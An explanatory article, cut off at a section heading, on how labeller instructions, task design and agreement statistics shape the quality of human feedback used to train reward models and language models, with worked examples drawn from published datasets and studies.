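# How labeller instructions and task design affect the quality of human feedback for training AI

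## How people's judgements become training data

In machine learning, human feedback means people's judgements about data or a model's outputs, which developers use to train or test a model. Some of this work involves sorting data, such as marking online comments as harmful or safe. Much of the rest concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots. For example, a person might read two answers to the same request and say which is better. The people who make these judgements are labellers, also called annotators, raters or crowd workers in papers. The team that designs the task, writes the instructions and uses the results is the requester.

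The best-known use of such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model towards outputs that people favour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

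Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied these steps to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used a screening test to choose 40 contractors as labellers. The labellers wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts (the text a user types in) and ranked the model's outputs for about 33,000. The last step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model replaced the labellers. On test prompts, labellers preferred the outputs of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

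Developers use human judgements because nobody can write down a formula for an engaging story or a tactful reply. Lambert points out that people can also tell a good answer from a bad one far more readily than they can produce a good one. In the September 2026 version of the book, Lambert reports that AI models have largely replaced people as writers of example answers, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

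### One task from start to finish

Companies seldom publish how they collect preferences. An exception is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, which released more than 40,000 comparisons along with the labellers' instructions.

They began with real users' chatbot prompts from two public collections. For each prompt, they generated two responses using two different models from a pool of 17. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed over 6,400 labellers in 77 countries and regions. Science items went to people with a relevant degree, and programming items to people who had worked as software engineers.

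A labeller first checked whether to skip the item, for instance because it contained someone's private details or required knowledge of events after July 2024. If not, the labeller rated each response from 1 to 5 on five scales, such as correctness and clarity, and explained the helpfulness rating in a few sentences. The labeller then compared the two responses on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero, or judged that neither was valid. Labellers could check facts with a search engine but could not use AI tools.

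Three to five people judged each item independently, and Wang and colleagues combined their answers into one. They removed any item that even one labeller had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining item, they kept the three scores closest to one another. If those three were more than two points apart, they dropped the item; otherwise, they used the rounded average. For example, if four labellers gave +2, +2, +1 and −2, the researchers would discard the −2, average the other three to get 1.67, and record the item as +2.

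Categories such as "spam" and "threat" can't be averaged, so the requester usually takes a majority vote, keeping the answer that most labellers gave. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three people decided which sentence in each of 478 pairs of scientific sentences claimed more than the evidence supported. The three people all gave different answers for two pairs, which therefore received no label. Majority vote removes mistakes that only a few labellers make, but not mistakes that most of them share.

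Wang and colleagues used the comparisons to train several reward models, then used those to adjust an existing language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Adjusting it with the reward model built from the English-language comparisons raised its score on the MT Bench test from 8.29 to 9.24. Another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, graded the test, so the gain is not direct evidence that people liked the new answers better.

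Commercial projects work in much the same way, but under more time pressure. According to Lambert, the buyer and the data company first agree on instructions, which are often intricate and full of corner cases. Labels then arrive in weekly batches. A contract of about $500,000 might run for six weeks, with the first weeks spent on calibration, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

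### Four kinds of judgement

Labellers give four kinds of judgement: ratings, preferences, written answers and simple sorting. The NVIDIA labellers gave ratings and preferences, and the contractors who worked on GPT-3 also wrote answers.

| Kind | What the labeller does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Class label | Puts an item in a category | "This comment is harmful." |
| Rating | Scores one item on a scale | "Helpfulness: 4 out of 5." |
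| Preference judgement | Says which of two or more outputs is better | "Response 2 is slightly better than Response 1." |
| Written demonstration | Writes the output the model should have given | Asked for a story about a bear at the beach, the labeller writes one. |

Requesters can convert some kinds of feedback into others. A ranking of four outputs, for example, gives six pairwise comparisons, although *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists ranking several outputs as a separate way of collecting feedback. Requesters can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one to the same prompt. Conversion can lose information. Lambert notes that some early projects asked labellers for a preference on an eight-point scale and then kept only which answer the labeller preferred.

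A rating, such as a 4 for helpfulness, describes an answer on its own, at least if labellers share an idea of what a 4 means. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier NVIDIA dataset with ratings from 0 to 4, the requesters therefore gave about 200 labellers written criteria for every level of every scale. A preference needs no shared scale, but it shows only that a labeller judged one answer better than the other, and both answers may be wrong.

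### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. Nobody tells it what the score should be. Developers start from an assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, about how scores relate to choices: the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the scores,

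P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change it.

Training works in the other direction, fitting scores to the labellers' choices. For each comparison, the training program calculates the probability the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the model scores A 1 point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. The program then adjusts the model's internal settings slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole dataset.

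The formula allows for disagreement between labellers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) interprets it as describing a noisy labeller, who usually picks the higher-scoring answer but sometimes doesn't. Suppose three labellers prefer answer A and one prefers answer B. If all four judgements go into training, the penalty for that pair is lowest when the predicted probability of preferring A is 0.75, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1. If the requester takes a majority vote first, only the preference for A remains, and nothing in that pair limits how large the gap can grow. In both cases, the training data doesn't record why the labellers disagreed, so a split caused by a careless labeller looks the same as one caused by an unclear instruction.

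### Agreement and kappa

Requesters check how often labellers agree before training a model on their answers. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two labellers gave the same answer. However, labellers can agree by chance, and very often do when one answer is much more common than the others.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it,

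kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two labellers would reach if each gave out labels at random in the proportions that he or she actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two labellers sort 100 comments, and their ten disagreements fall evenly in both directions.

| | Labeller 2: harmful | Labeller 2: safe | Total |
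|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Labeller 1: safe | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 comments, so raw agreement is 0.90. Each calls 10% of the comments harmful and 90% safe. By chance they would both say "harmful" 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of the time and both say "safe" 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 of the time, which makes chance agreement 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If they had instead agreed on 45 harmful and 45 safe comments, with the same ten disagreements, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

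Chen and colleagues found an extreme case of this. In one part of their task, the second sentence in each of 55 pairs was only a more formal version of the first, so the right answer was nearly always "same". Three labellers reached a raw agreement of 0.976, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.324. These figures are consistent with 162 of the 165 labels being "same" and the three exceptions falling on two pairs. Chance agreement would then be about 0.964, and kappa measures only how much of the remaining 0.036 the labellers achieved. Chen and colleagues had set their minimum standard in terms of raw agreement because a minimum kappa would have excluded one of the cleanest parts of their data.

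Labellers can agree on most items and still have a low kappa if most of the labels fall in one category. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), three reviewers marked up 232 accounts of aviation incidents. They agreed unanimously on whether an account contained any "event" 94.4% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.052. In the Danish part of *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), 277 of 300 labels fell in one category. Pairs of labellers agreed 89% of the time, but kappa was 0.25. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that depends less on how common each label is, was 0.88 for the same data. The usual rule of thumb, that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong, can therefore mislead badly unless the reader also knows the mix of labels.

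A low kappa can still indicate a real problem. In the worked case, the two labellers marked 15 comments as harmful between them but agreed on only five of those. That disagreement matters to a requester who wants to catch harmful comments, and the raw agreement figure of 0.90 hides it.

Agreement measures for ratings and graded preferences also need to account for the size of each disagreement, because a 1 against a 5 is a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts large gaps more heavily, and Krippendorff's alpha can do the same. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it also works with many labellers and missing answers. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), alpha was 0.571 for one labeller's grade on a scale from 0 to 4, while the average grade of a whole panel had a reliability of 0.802 on a related measure.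 The higher reliability of averaged grades is the main argument for paying several people to judge the same item.

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between labellers, of 0.890 for their preference data. They credit this partly to their filtering, which removed outlying answers and the most disputed items, so the figure describes the finished dataset and not how much the labellers agreed at first. Even without filtering, high agreement would show only that the labellers were consistent, and consistent labellers can all make the same mistake.

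### Instructions and task design

The requester controls the instructions and the task design from the start. Instructions are everything the labeller is told about how to judge: the definitions, the rules, the procedure, and any worked examples (items shown with their correct label, often with the reason). Task design is the rest of the set-up, including the choice of items, the wording and order of the questions, the answer options, the number of labellers per item, and whether the requester runs a small pilot first.

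Labeller instructions and task design interact. The NVIDIA task was designed with a preference scale that had no zero, so labellers who found two responses equally good still had to pick one. The written rule for such ties was to slightly prefer the shorter response. When labellers followed this rule, a tie in quality was recorded as a slight preference for the shorter response.

The effect of written guidelines can be hard to isolate, because contractors also train labellers and outsiders rarely see that training. Scale AI's labellers mostly called one response "better", while Translated's labellers, who judged the multilingual items under nearly the same guidelines, gave many more hedged answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI had trained its labellers, openly or not, to give firmer verdicts. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from the older of the two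 collections, were easier, so the responses differed less. However, the programming prompts came from the same collection, and Scale AI's labellers gave firm verdicts on those too.

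## What counts as good feedback

Requesters usually judge the quality of labels by how often labellers agree. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement statistics, gives the reasoning behind this, which is that the consistency of people's judgements determines whether a dataset is valid. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reject that view in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, for which they reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. In the social science terms they use, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result and valid if it captures what the requester wants to know, so agreement is evidence only of reliability.

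One interviewee described a project in which a change meant to improve agreement between labellers lost information that may have mattered. The team was marking trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as suggestions that a woman had wanted sex. Speakers kept interrupting each other, and the labellers couldn't tell whether to count an exchange once or three times. To improve agreement, the team switched from labelling sentences to labelling longer passages. A suggestion repeated within a passage then counted only once, although the interviewee believed that repetition affects listeners.

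A requester might want to know whether an item breaks a company's rule, whether a statement is true, how opinion divides in a country, or what one person likes. Instructions that are good for one of these purposes can be bad for another.

### One standard or many views

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways of handling labellers' opinions. In prescriptive labelling, the requester writes one standard and asks every labeller to apply it, whatever they think of it themselves. A social media company needs this kind of labelling if it wants a model to enforce its content policy. In descriptive labelling, the requester asks labellers for their own views and treats the results as a survey, which is what a researcher needs to learn which groups find which posts hateful.

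The choice between prescriptive and descriptive labelling affects the instructions, the number of labellers and how to interpret disagreement. Prescriptive labelling needs detailed rules, which can get very long. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages. When labellers disagree, either somebody has misapplied the rules or the rules have a gap, and the requester should find out which. Descriptive labelling needs only a short question but many more people. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected opinions from 641 labellers, but on only 15 posts. Disagreement in a descriptive dataset may be a real difference of opinion or a mistake, and the labels alone don't show which. A majority vote would discard the minority views that the requester set out to record.

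Requesters often choose neither approach. Röttger and colleagues examined 11 datasets of abusive language and found two that followed neither. One of these gave labellers 11 detailed criteria for hate speech, but one criterion covered "problematic" hashtags and left labellers to decide what was problematic. The labels in such a dataset don't reflect one consistent standard, and they aren't a usable survey of opinion either.

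To show the difference in practice, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the UK to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but each group read different instructions.

| Group | What labellers read | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", with a request to ignore what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
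| Full guidelines | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a request to set personal feelings aside and a link to detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | The same question about criteria, with a brief definition: abusive, and aimed at a protected group or its members | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The full guidelines raised agreement a great deal, but the short definition did not raise it. Labellers with the short definition also tended to disagree about the same posts as labellers who gave their own views, which suggests that they were giving their own views too. The mix of labels can distort kappa, but it doesn't explain this result, because raw agreement and kappa together imply that roughly four-fifths of the labels fell in one category in all three groups.

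The size of the effect is less certain. Röttger and colleagues picked only posts on which three earlier labellers had split two to one, so there was more disagreement to remove than in an ordinary sample. The prompt for the short-definition group also left out the request to set feelings aside, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the request. The 20 people with full guidelines clearly applied much the same standard, but Röttger and colleagues report no comparison with expert labels, so it may not have been exactly the standard the guidelines' writers intended.

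Even with a clear rule, a requester has to decide what to ask labellers. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Some labellers saw only the features and said whether each was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a labeller ticked any of them. Other labellers read the rule itself and said whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged each item in each version of the task.

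Labellers who ticked features gave answers that implied more violations than those of labellers who judged whether the rule was broken. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Giving the first group some context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the gap. People seem to want a clearer case when they know they are accusing somebody of breaking a rule. A requester who wants to know what people would count as a violation should ask about violations, even though the question about features looks more objective.

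### Why a developer should listen to a labeller

Coyne (2026), a philosopher at the University of Toronto, asks in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* what gives a labeller's answer its weight. Coyne distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension.** Labellers stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. The aim is to reproduce the designers' own view, so the designers can overrule a labeller whenever they disagree.
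- **Evidence.** A labeller's answer is a reason to believe something, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Designers who ignore it are ignoring evidence.
- **Authority.** Labellers act as representatives of the public, a kind of small legislature. Their decision gives developers a reason to act even if the developers think it is mistaken.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain a rap song, and the reply quotes a slur from the lyrics. The requester wants to know whether the reply is offensive. The table below has two rows for evidence because evidence about facts and opinions requires different methods.

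| Role | Question | Labellers | Check on the work | Combining the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Does this reply break our policy on slurs?" | People who reliably decide as the designers would | The designers' gold labels, and agreement | Majority vote |
| Evidence about a fact | "Given what you know about this word, does quoting it here demean anyone?" | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Agreement between independent labellers | Majority vote |
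| Evidence about a community's view | "Do you find this reply offensive?" | A representative sample of the community | Whether the sample matches the community | The share who say yes |
| Authority | "Should the chatbot be able to give this reply?" | A random, representative sample of the public | Whether the selection was fair and the developers respected the result | Usually majority vote, with some protection for minorities |

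Coyne considers gold labels and agreement unsuitable for surveying a community or exercising authority, because there is no reason to expect a varied population to agree. The checks in those two rows are the ones a pollster or an election official would make.

Suppose 60 out of 100 labellers answer "yes, it's offensive". If they were supposed to extend the designers' judgement, and the designers think quoting lyrics is fine, 60 people got it wrong and the instructions need fixing. If the question was factual, the majority answer is fairly weak evidence and could easily be wrong if the other 40 include most of the people who know the word's history. If the aim was to learn what the community thinks, the result is 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for a random sample. Recording the result only as "offensive" would hide the other 40%. With only 10 labellers, the margin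 would be about 30 points, too wide to tell the requester much.

The 60 answers don't settle the question of authority, because a person can find a reply offensive and still think a chatbot should be able to give it. A requester who wants the public to decide what a chatbot can say has to ask people that directly, since asking whether a reply is offensive measures something else. A later section covers the effects of wording in general.

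Coyne recommends judging offensiveness by evidence of the community's view, arguing that a reply is offensive only because people take offence at it. That seems reasonable, but the requester still has to choose the community. A national sample of 100 might include only two or three members of the group a slur targets, and their answers would hardly affect the total. Coyne allows for weighting answers by group, but choosing the weights means deciding whose offence matters more.

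Coyne would leave the chatbot's tone to the company, a factual question such as a medication dose to people with expertise, and the handling of political controversies to public authority. Coyne's roles don't correspond exactly to prescriptive and descriptive labelling, because a pharmacist who checks a dose is neither applying the company's rule nor offering a personal opinion.

Mixing roles in one project can cause problems. Extension and authority are incompatible, because a requester who selects labellers for agreeing with the designers, and corrects them when they don't, can't then claim that the public decided. Coyne worries that companies could make that claim anyway and shift responsibility onto labellers they controlled throughout. Extension and evidence also usually conflict, unless the designers want to follow the facts or the community's opinion. Evidence and authority are compatible,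 as in a jury, whose verdict carries weight both because juries often get things right and because of how courts choose them.

Vague instructions can accidentally mix the roles. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained GPT-3 with human feedback, wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences as researchers, which is the extension role. Coyne points out that they also told labellers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. One labeller might then try to guess company policy while another gives a personal opinion. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why labellers in such projects often disagree. No one has tested this directly, although the results from the short-definition group in Röttger and colleagues' experiment are consistent with it.

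Coyne's solution is to collect judgements about different qualities separately, with different labellers and instructions for each. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality should count when the qualities conflict. Coyne notes that a project that collects only one overall preference has the same problem, because it leaves the weighting to the labellers.

### When labellers have no settled view

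All of these approaches assume that labellers have a judgement to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that labellers often may not have one. They start from survey research, where the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people who were asked the same political questions at different times gave only weakly related answers on several issues. Many people apparently had no opinion and answered anyway.

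Ghafouri and colleagues sort labellers' answers into four categories. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but wants to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. A constructed preference is a view that someone forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so it may change with the wording or the context. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, for example when a labeller misunderstands the scale. A genuine preference reflects what the labeller values, and it should mostly stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded.

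To tell these apart, they propose four consistency tests:

1. Show the labeller the same item again later. Different answers suggest a non-attitude.
2. Show the same request in different words. Different answers suggest a constructed preference.
3. Swap the order of the two responses. If the preference changes, the labeller may be putting in too little effort.
4. Ask about several items that involve the same value, and see whether the answers fit together.

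Two scores on a 100-point scale usually count as consistent if they are within 15 points of each other. But a labeller who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the requester meant "comforting", will pass every consistency test despite misunderstanding the task.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first test to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which 1,500 people talked to language models about topics of their choice and scored the replies. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical replies to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person wrote "Hello" three times, got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement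 artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are in the dataset, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent cases. The classification also depends heavily on their own view of which subjects people can have preferences about. They thought that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks as non-attitudes. Some of these cases may have a more ordinary explanation. Four models answered each opening message in PRISM, and the researchers did not match cases by the other models' replies. A person might reasonably give "Hi there!" a higher score next to three bad replies than next to three better ones.

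To test the effect of rewording, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Labellers saw one example for each end of the scale and used their own values for everything in between. One researcher identified three pairs of prompts as equivalent, and in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, the same person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One labeller gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 24% of comparisons for the reactor prompts and 5% for a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives. However, a labeller could fairly have thought that "ignoring alarms" made the first reactor request worse.

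#### The 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent labellers changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. For this they used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and divided how much each labeller's scores varied within a theme by how much they varied across random groups of prompts. They then split the labellers into a more consistent and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew five people from each half and from the whole group, and compared the majority verdicts.

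The headline figure of 28 out of 150 prompts appears to be the sum of two results. Using only the more consistent half of the labellers changed the verdict on 17 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Only the 17 changes result from filtering out inconsistent labellers. Similarly, the paper describes filtering as shifting average ratings by 13.2 points, but this is the gap between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

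The measure is also doubtful. Li and colleagues wrote prompts that ranged from benign to clearly harmful. An attentive labeller who gives 20 to a mild question involving children and 95 to a dangerous one has scores that vary a lot within that theme, and so looks less consistent than someone who gives 95 to anything that mentions children. This could explain why the "consistent" labellers gave higher harm ratings on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign that inconsistent labellers are too permissive. They also report no comparison with randomly chosen halves, which would probably change some verdicts too, since most of the prompts were borderline by design.

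#### What remains of the challenge

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another, but they expect more problems with unfamiliar, abstract or value-laden questions. They say it is still unknown how common these problems are and whether filtering the feedback would improve a reward model.

A small experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the concession some support. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies and then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, including 73.9% of those where they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". Guessing would give about 50%, or a little less because people could also answer "about the same". A "slightly better" therefore seems to carry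 much less information than a "much better", though with so few people the difference might be chance, and even the strong preferences changed about a quarter of the time.

Answers from labellers without a view average out if they are random, which is the obvious reply to Ghafouri and colleagues, but not if those labellers share a bias. Suppose half the labellers have a real view and 80% of them prefer response A, while the other half have no view. If the second half choose at random, A gets 65% of the votes and still wins. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap that best fits the votes shrinks from 1.4 (for the labellers with a view alone) to 0.6, so the reward model learns the right preference but more weakly. If 90% of the labellers without a view instead choose B because it is longer, A gets only 45% and loses. Collecting more labels fixes the random errors but not the preference for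 length.

In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement came mainly from stable differences between labellers, and particular pairs of labellers consistently agreed or disagreed. This is evidence against treating most disagreement as noise, because people who answer at random don't produce such patterns. People who consistently misread the instructions might, however, so the patterns don't show that the disagreements were about values.

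### What agreement shows

Agreement is most useful when labellers are applying a stated rule. If they often disagree, something is probably wrong with the rule, the labellers or the items. But the requester should look at the mix of labels first, since kappa may be low only because one label is very common. High agreement is weaker evidence than low agreement, because labellers can all misread a rule in the same way. To detect that, the requester needs gold labels from someone who knows what the rule is supposed to mean. These have to cover the whole range of cases, or they will miss the same errors every time.

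The argument that agreement is evidence of truth on factual questions goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. If five labellers each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time. But if the question is misleading and each labeller has only a 30% chance of being right, the majority will be right just 16% of the time. Two labellers will agree 58% of the time in both cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so the requester can't tell from the agreement rate whether the labellers are mostly right or mostly wrong. The requester needs some other reason to trust them, such as their expertise or their record on questions with known answers.

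If the aim is to find out what a community thinks, the level of agreement is part of the result. When opinion is split 60 to 40, good labels will show that split, and removing disputed items to improve agreement will make the data worse. High agreement may only mean that the labellers were similar. But disagreement doesn't necessarily reflect different values. Li and colleagues found that labellers' backgrounds and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings when taken one at a time and about 7% when combined with one another, while features of the prompts explained 27%.

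A better check for this purpose is whether the overall result is repeatable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests how people react to advertising in chatbot replies, repeatedly divided its labels into random halves and estimated preferences separately from each half. The reliability was about 0.97 whether or not the replies carried an advertising label. Another group of similar labellers would probably give much the same overall result, even if many individuals changed their minds. The check can't show whether the labellers resemble the people who will use the chatbot.

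When labellers have the authority to decide a question, agreement among them doesn't matter much. A 51–49 vote can settle the question just as a unanimous one can, provided that the labellers were selected fairly and understood what they were deciding. Training them until they agree would defeat the purpose of asking them.

A requester who wants to know about individual preferences should ask each person the same question twice, but few do. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found only 56 papers reporting such a check among more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on computers and language. One of their interviewees doubted that anyone had ever done it. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. A labeller whose answers keep changing may be careless or may have no firm view. One who gives the same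 answers both times but disagrees with everyone else may have different values or may have understood the question differently, and the requester will have to ask which.

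## Why labels go wrong: careless work, hard items and unclear tasks

Suppose a requester shows labellers two chatbot replies to a question about the maximum daily dose of a painkiller and asks which is better. One reply gives the correct dose in a single blunt line. The other is friendly and thorough but gets the dose slightly wrong. The requester wants the correct reply to win, but a labeller picks the friendly one. This could have happened in four ways:

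- **Slip.** The labeller meant to pick the correct reply and clicked the wrong button.
- **Low effort.** The labeller read neither reply and picked the longer one.
- **Difficulty.** The labeller read both replies carefully but didn't know the dose. A pharmacist would have known.
- **Ambiguity.** The labeller knew the dose, but the instructions asked only for the "better" reply, and the labeller thought tone mattered more than a small error. A pharmacist couldn't have told which reply the requester wanted either.

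An expert can resolve a difficult item but not an ambiguous one, because that requires knowing what the requester wants. Some tasks have both problems. *What Is Unclear?* (Nouri, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) reprints a task from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where requesters post small paid jobs. The whole description was "Do a google search to make sure site is indexed." Someone who knows about search engines could explain "indexed", but not what the labeller should submit as proof.

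All four errors put the same wrong label in the dataset, but they leave different traces and need different remedies.

| Source | What the requester may notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Scattered errors that the labeller corrects on a second look | Several labellers per item, and a chance to change an answer |
| Low effort | Very fast answers, the same button every time, mistakes on easy items | Checks during the work, fair pay, enough time, and removing labellers who still don't try |
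| Difficulty | Mistakes on items that need special knowledge, where experts agree | Labellers with that knowledge, training, or permission to look things up |
| Ambiguity | Careful labellers split, or agree on a reading the requester didn't intend | A rule that settles the case |

Choosing the wrong remedy can be expensive. If the instructions don't say whether tone matters more than a small error, hiring pharmacists as labellers won't settle the question. A longer rulebook won't help when labellers aren't reading the current one.

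### What a majority vote can repair

Majority vote works well against careless mistakes, because labellers make them on different items. It can also help with difficult items, by Condorcet's argument, as long as labellers are usually right and make their mistakes independently.

Suppose nine labellers answer a yes-or-no question and each has probability p of being right. The majority is right if at least five of them are. The probability of exactly k being right is

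C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k),

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of nine. Adding up the results for k = 5 to 9 gives 0.90 if p is 0.7. But if an unclear instruction leads 60% of labellers to the same wrong answer, p is 0.4 and the total is only 0.27.

| Labellers per item | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
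|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

Most datasets contain both kinds of item, which can hide the problem. Suppose labellers are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 40% of the time on the rest, which they tend to misread. With one labeller per item, 64% of the labels are correct overall. A majority vote of nine labellers raises this to 77%, so the requester sees a clear improvement even though the labels for the misread items have become worse. Accuracy reaches about 82% with 25 labellers, then falls back towards 80% as more are added, because the majority becomes almost always right on the clear items and almost always wrong on the misread ones.

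Majority vote is fairly robust to a little carelessness. If one of the nine labellers in the 70% case guesses at random, the majority is still right 87% of the time. If one deliberately picks the answer they think is wrong, it's right 85% of the time. However, voting can't correct a shortcut that most labellers take, such as choosing the longer reply, and it can't correct any mistakes when each item has only one labeller.

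### The argument that requesters share the blame

People have traditionally blamed labellers for poor labels, as Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues (2017), in *Prototype tasks*, point out in a paper on trying tasks out before launch. Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017), in *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality*, argue that requesters often don't realise their task is unclear, so they take bad answers for bad faith and refuse to pay. The argument for shifting some of the blame to requesters can be set out in five premises:

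1. Labellers can reliably give the label the requester wants only if they can tell which label that is.
2. Instructions often leave this open for at least some items.
3. Many labellers answer anyway.
4. Some of those answers are wrong, however hard the labellers try.
5. The requester wrote the instructions, knows what the labels are for, and is in the best position to find and fill the gaps.

If all five are true, requesters are responsible for some of the errors. The argument doesn't show how many, and labellers could be responsible for the rest.

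The first premise is nearly true by definition, though labellers can often work out what a requester wants from common sense or from similar tasks. The third has some support from a survey by Gadiraju and colleagues of 100 workers on CrowdFlower, another crowd work site. About 27% said they completed more than half of the unclear tasks they came across, and another 27% completed fewer than a tenth. Workers have an obvious reason to go ahead, since skipping a task means earning nothing from it and about 36% of those surveyed earned their main income this way. Some tried to understand the task first, with around a fifth using a translator for more than half of the tasks they completed.

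In *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) ran a small experiment with eight versions of the instructions for one task. Labellers had to extract information from a picture and provide a shortened web address. One version broke all seven rules for good instructions that the researchers had gathered from requesters' guides, and each of the others followed a single rule. Fifteen people completed each version, and many forgot to shorten the address. Compared with labellers who got the version that broke every rule, those who were told which tools to use were 30 percentage points more accurate, and those who were given an example were 20 points more accurate.

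With so few people, a gap had to reach 32 points to be statistically significant, and neither result did. Both versions did significantly better than a version that followed only the rule to keep questions independent of one another. Wu and Quinn concluded that instructions can affect accuracy, but that labellers cope with flawed ones better than people generally think. The fourth premise is therefore plausible, but flawed instructions may cause fewer errors than their number of flaws would suggest.

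The fifth premise is strongest for requesters who never tried the task themselves. It's weaker for gaps nobody could have predicted, although a requester who finds one during the work can still fix it.

### How common flawed instructions are

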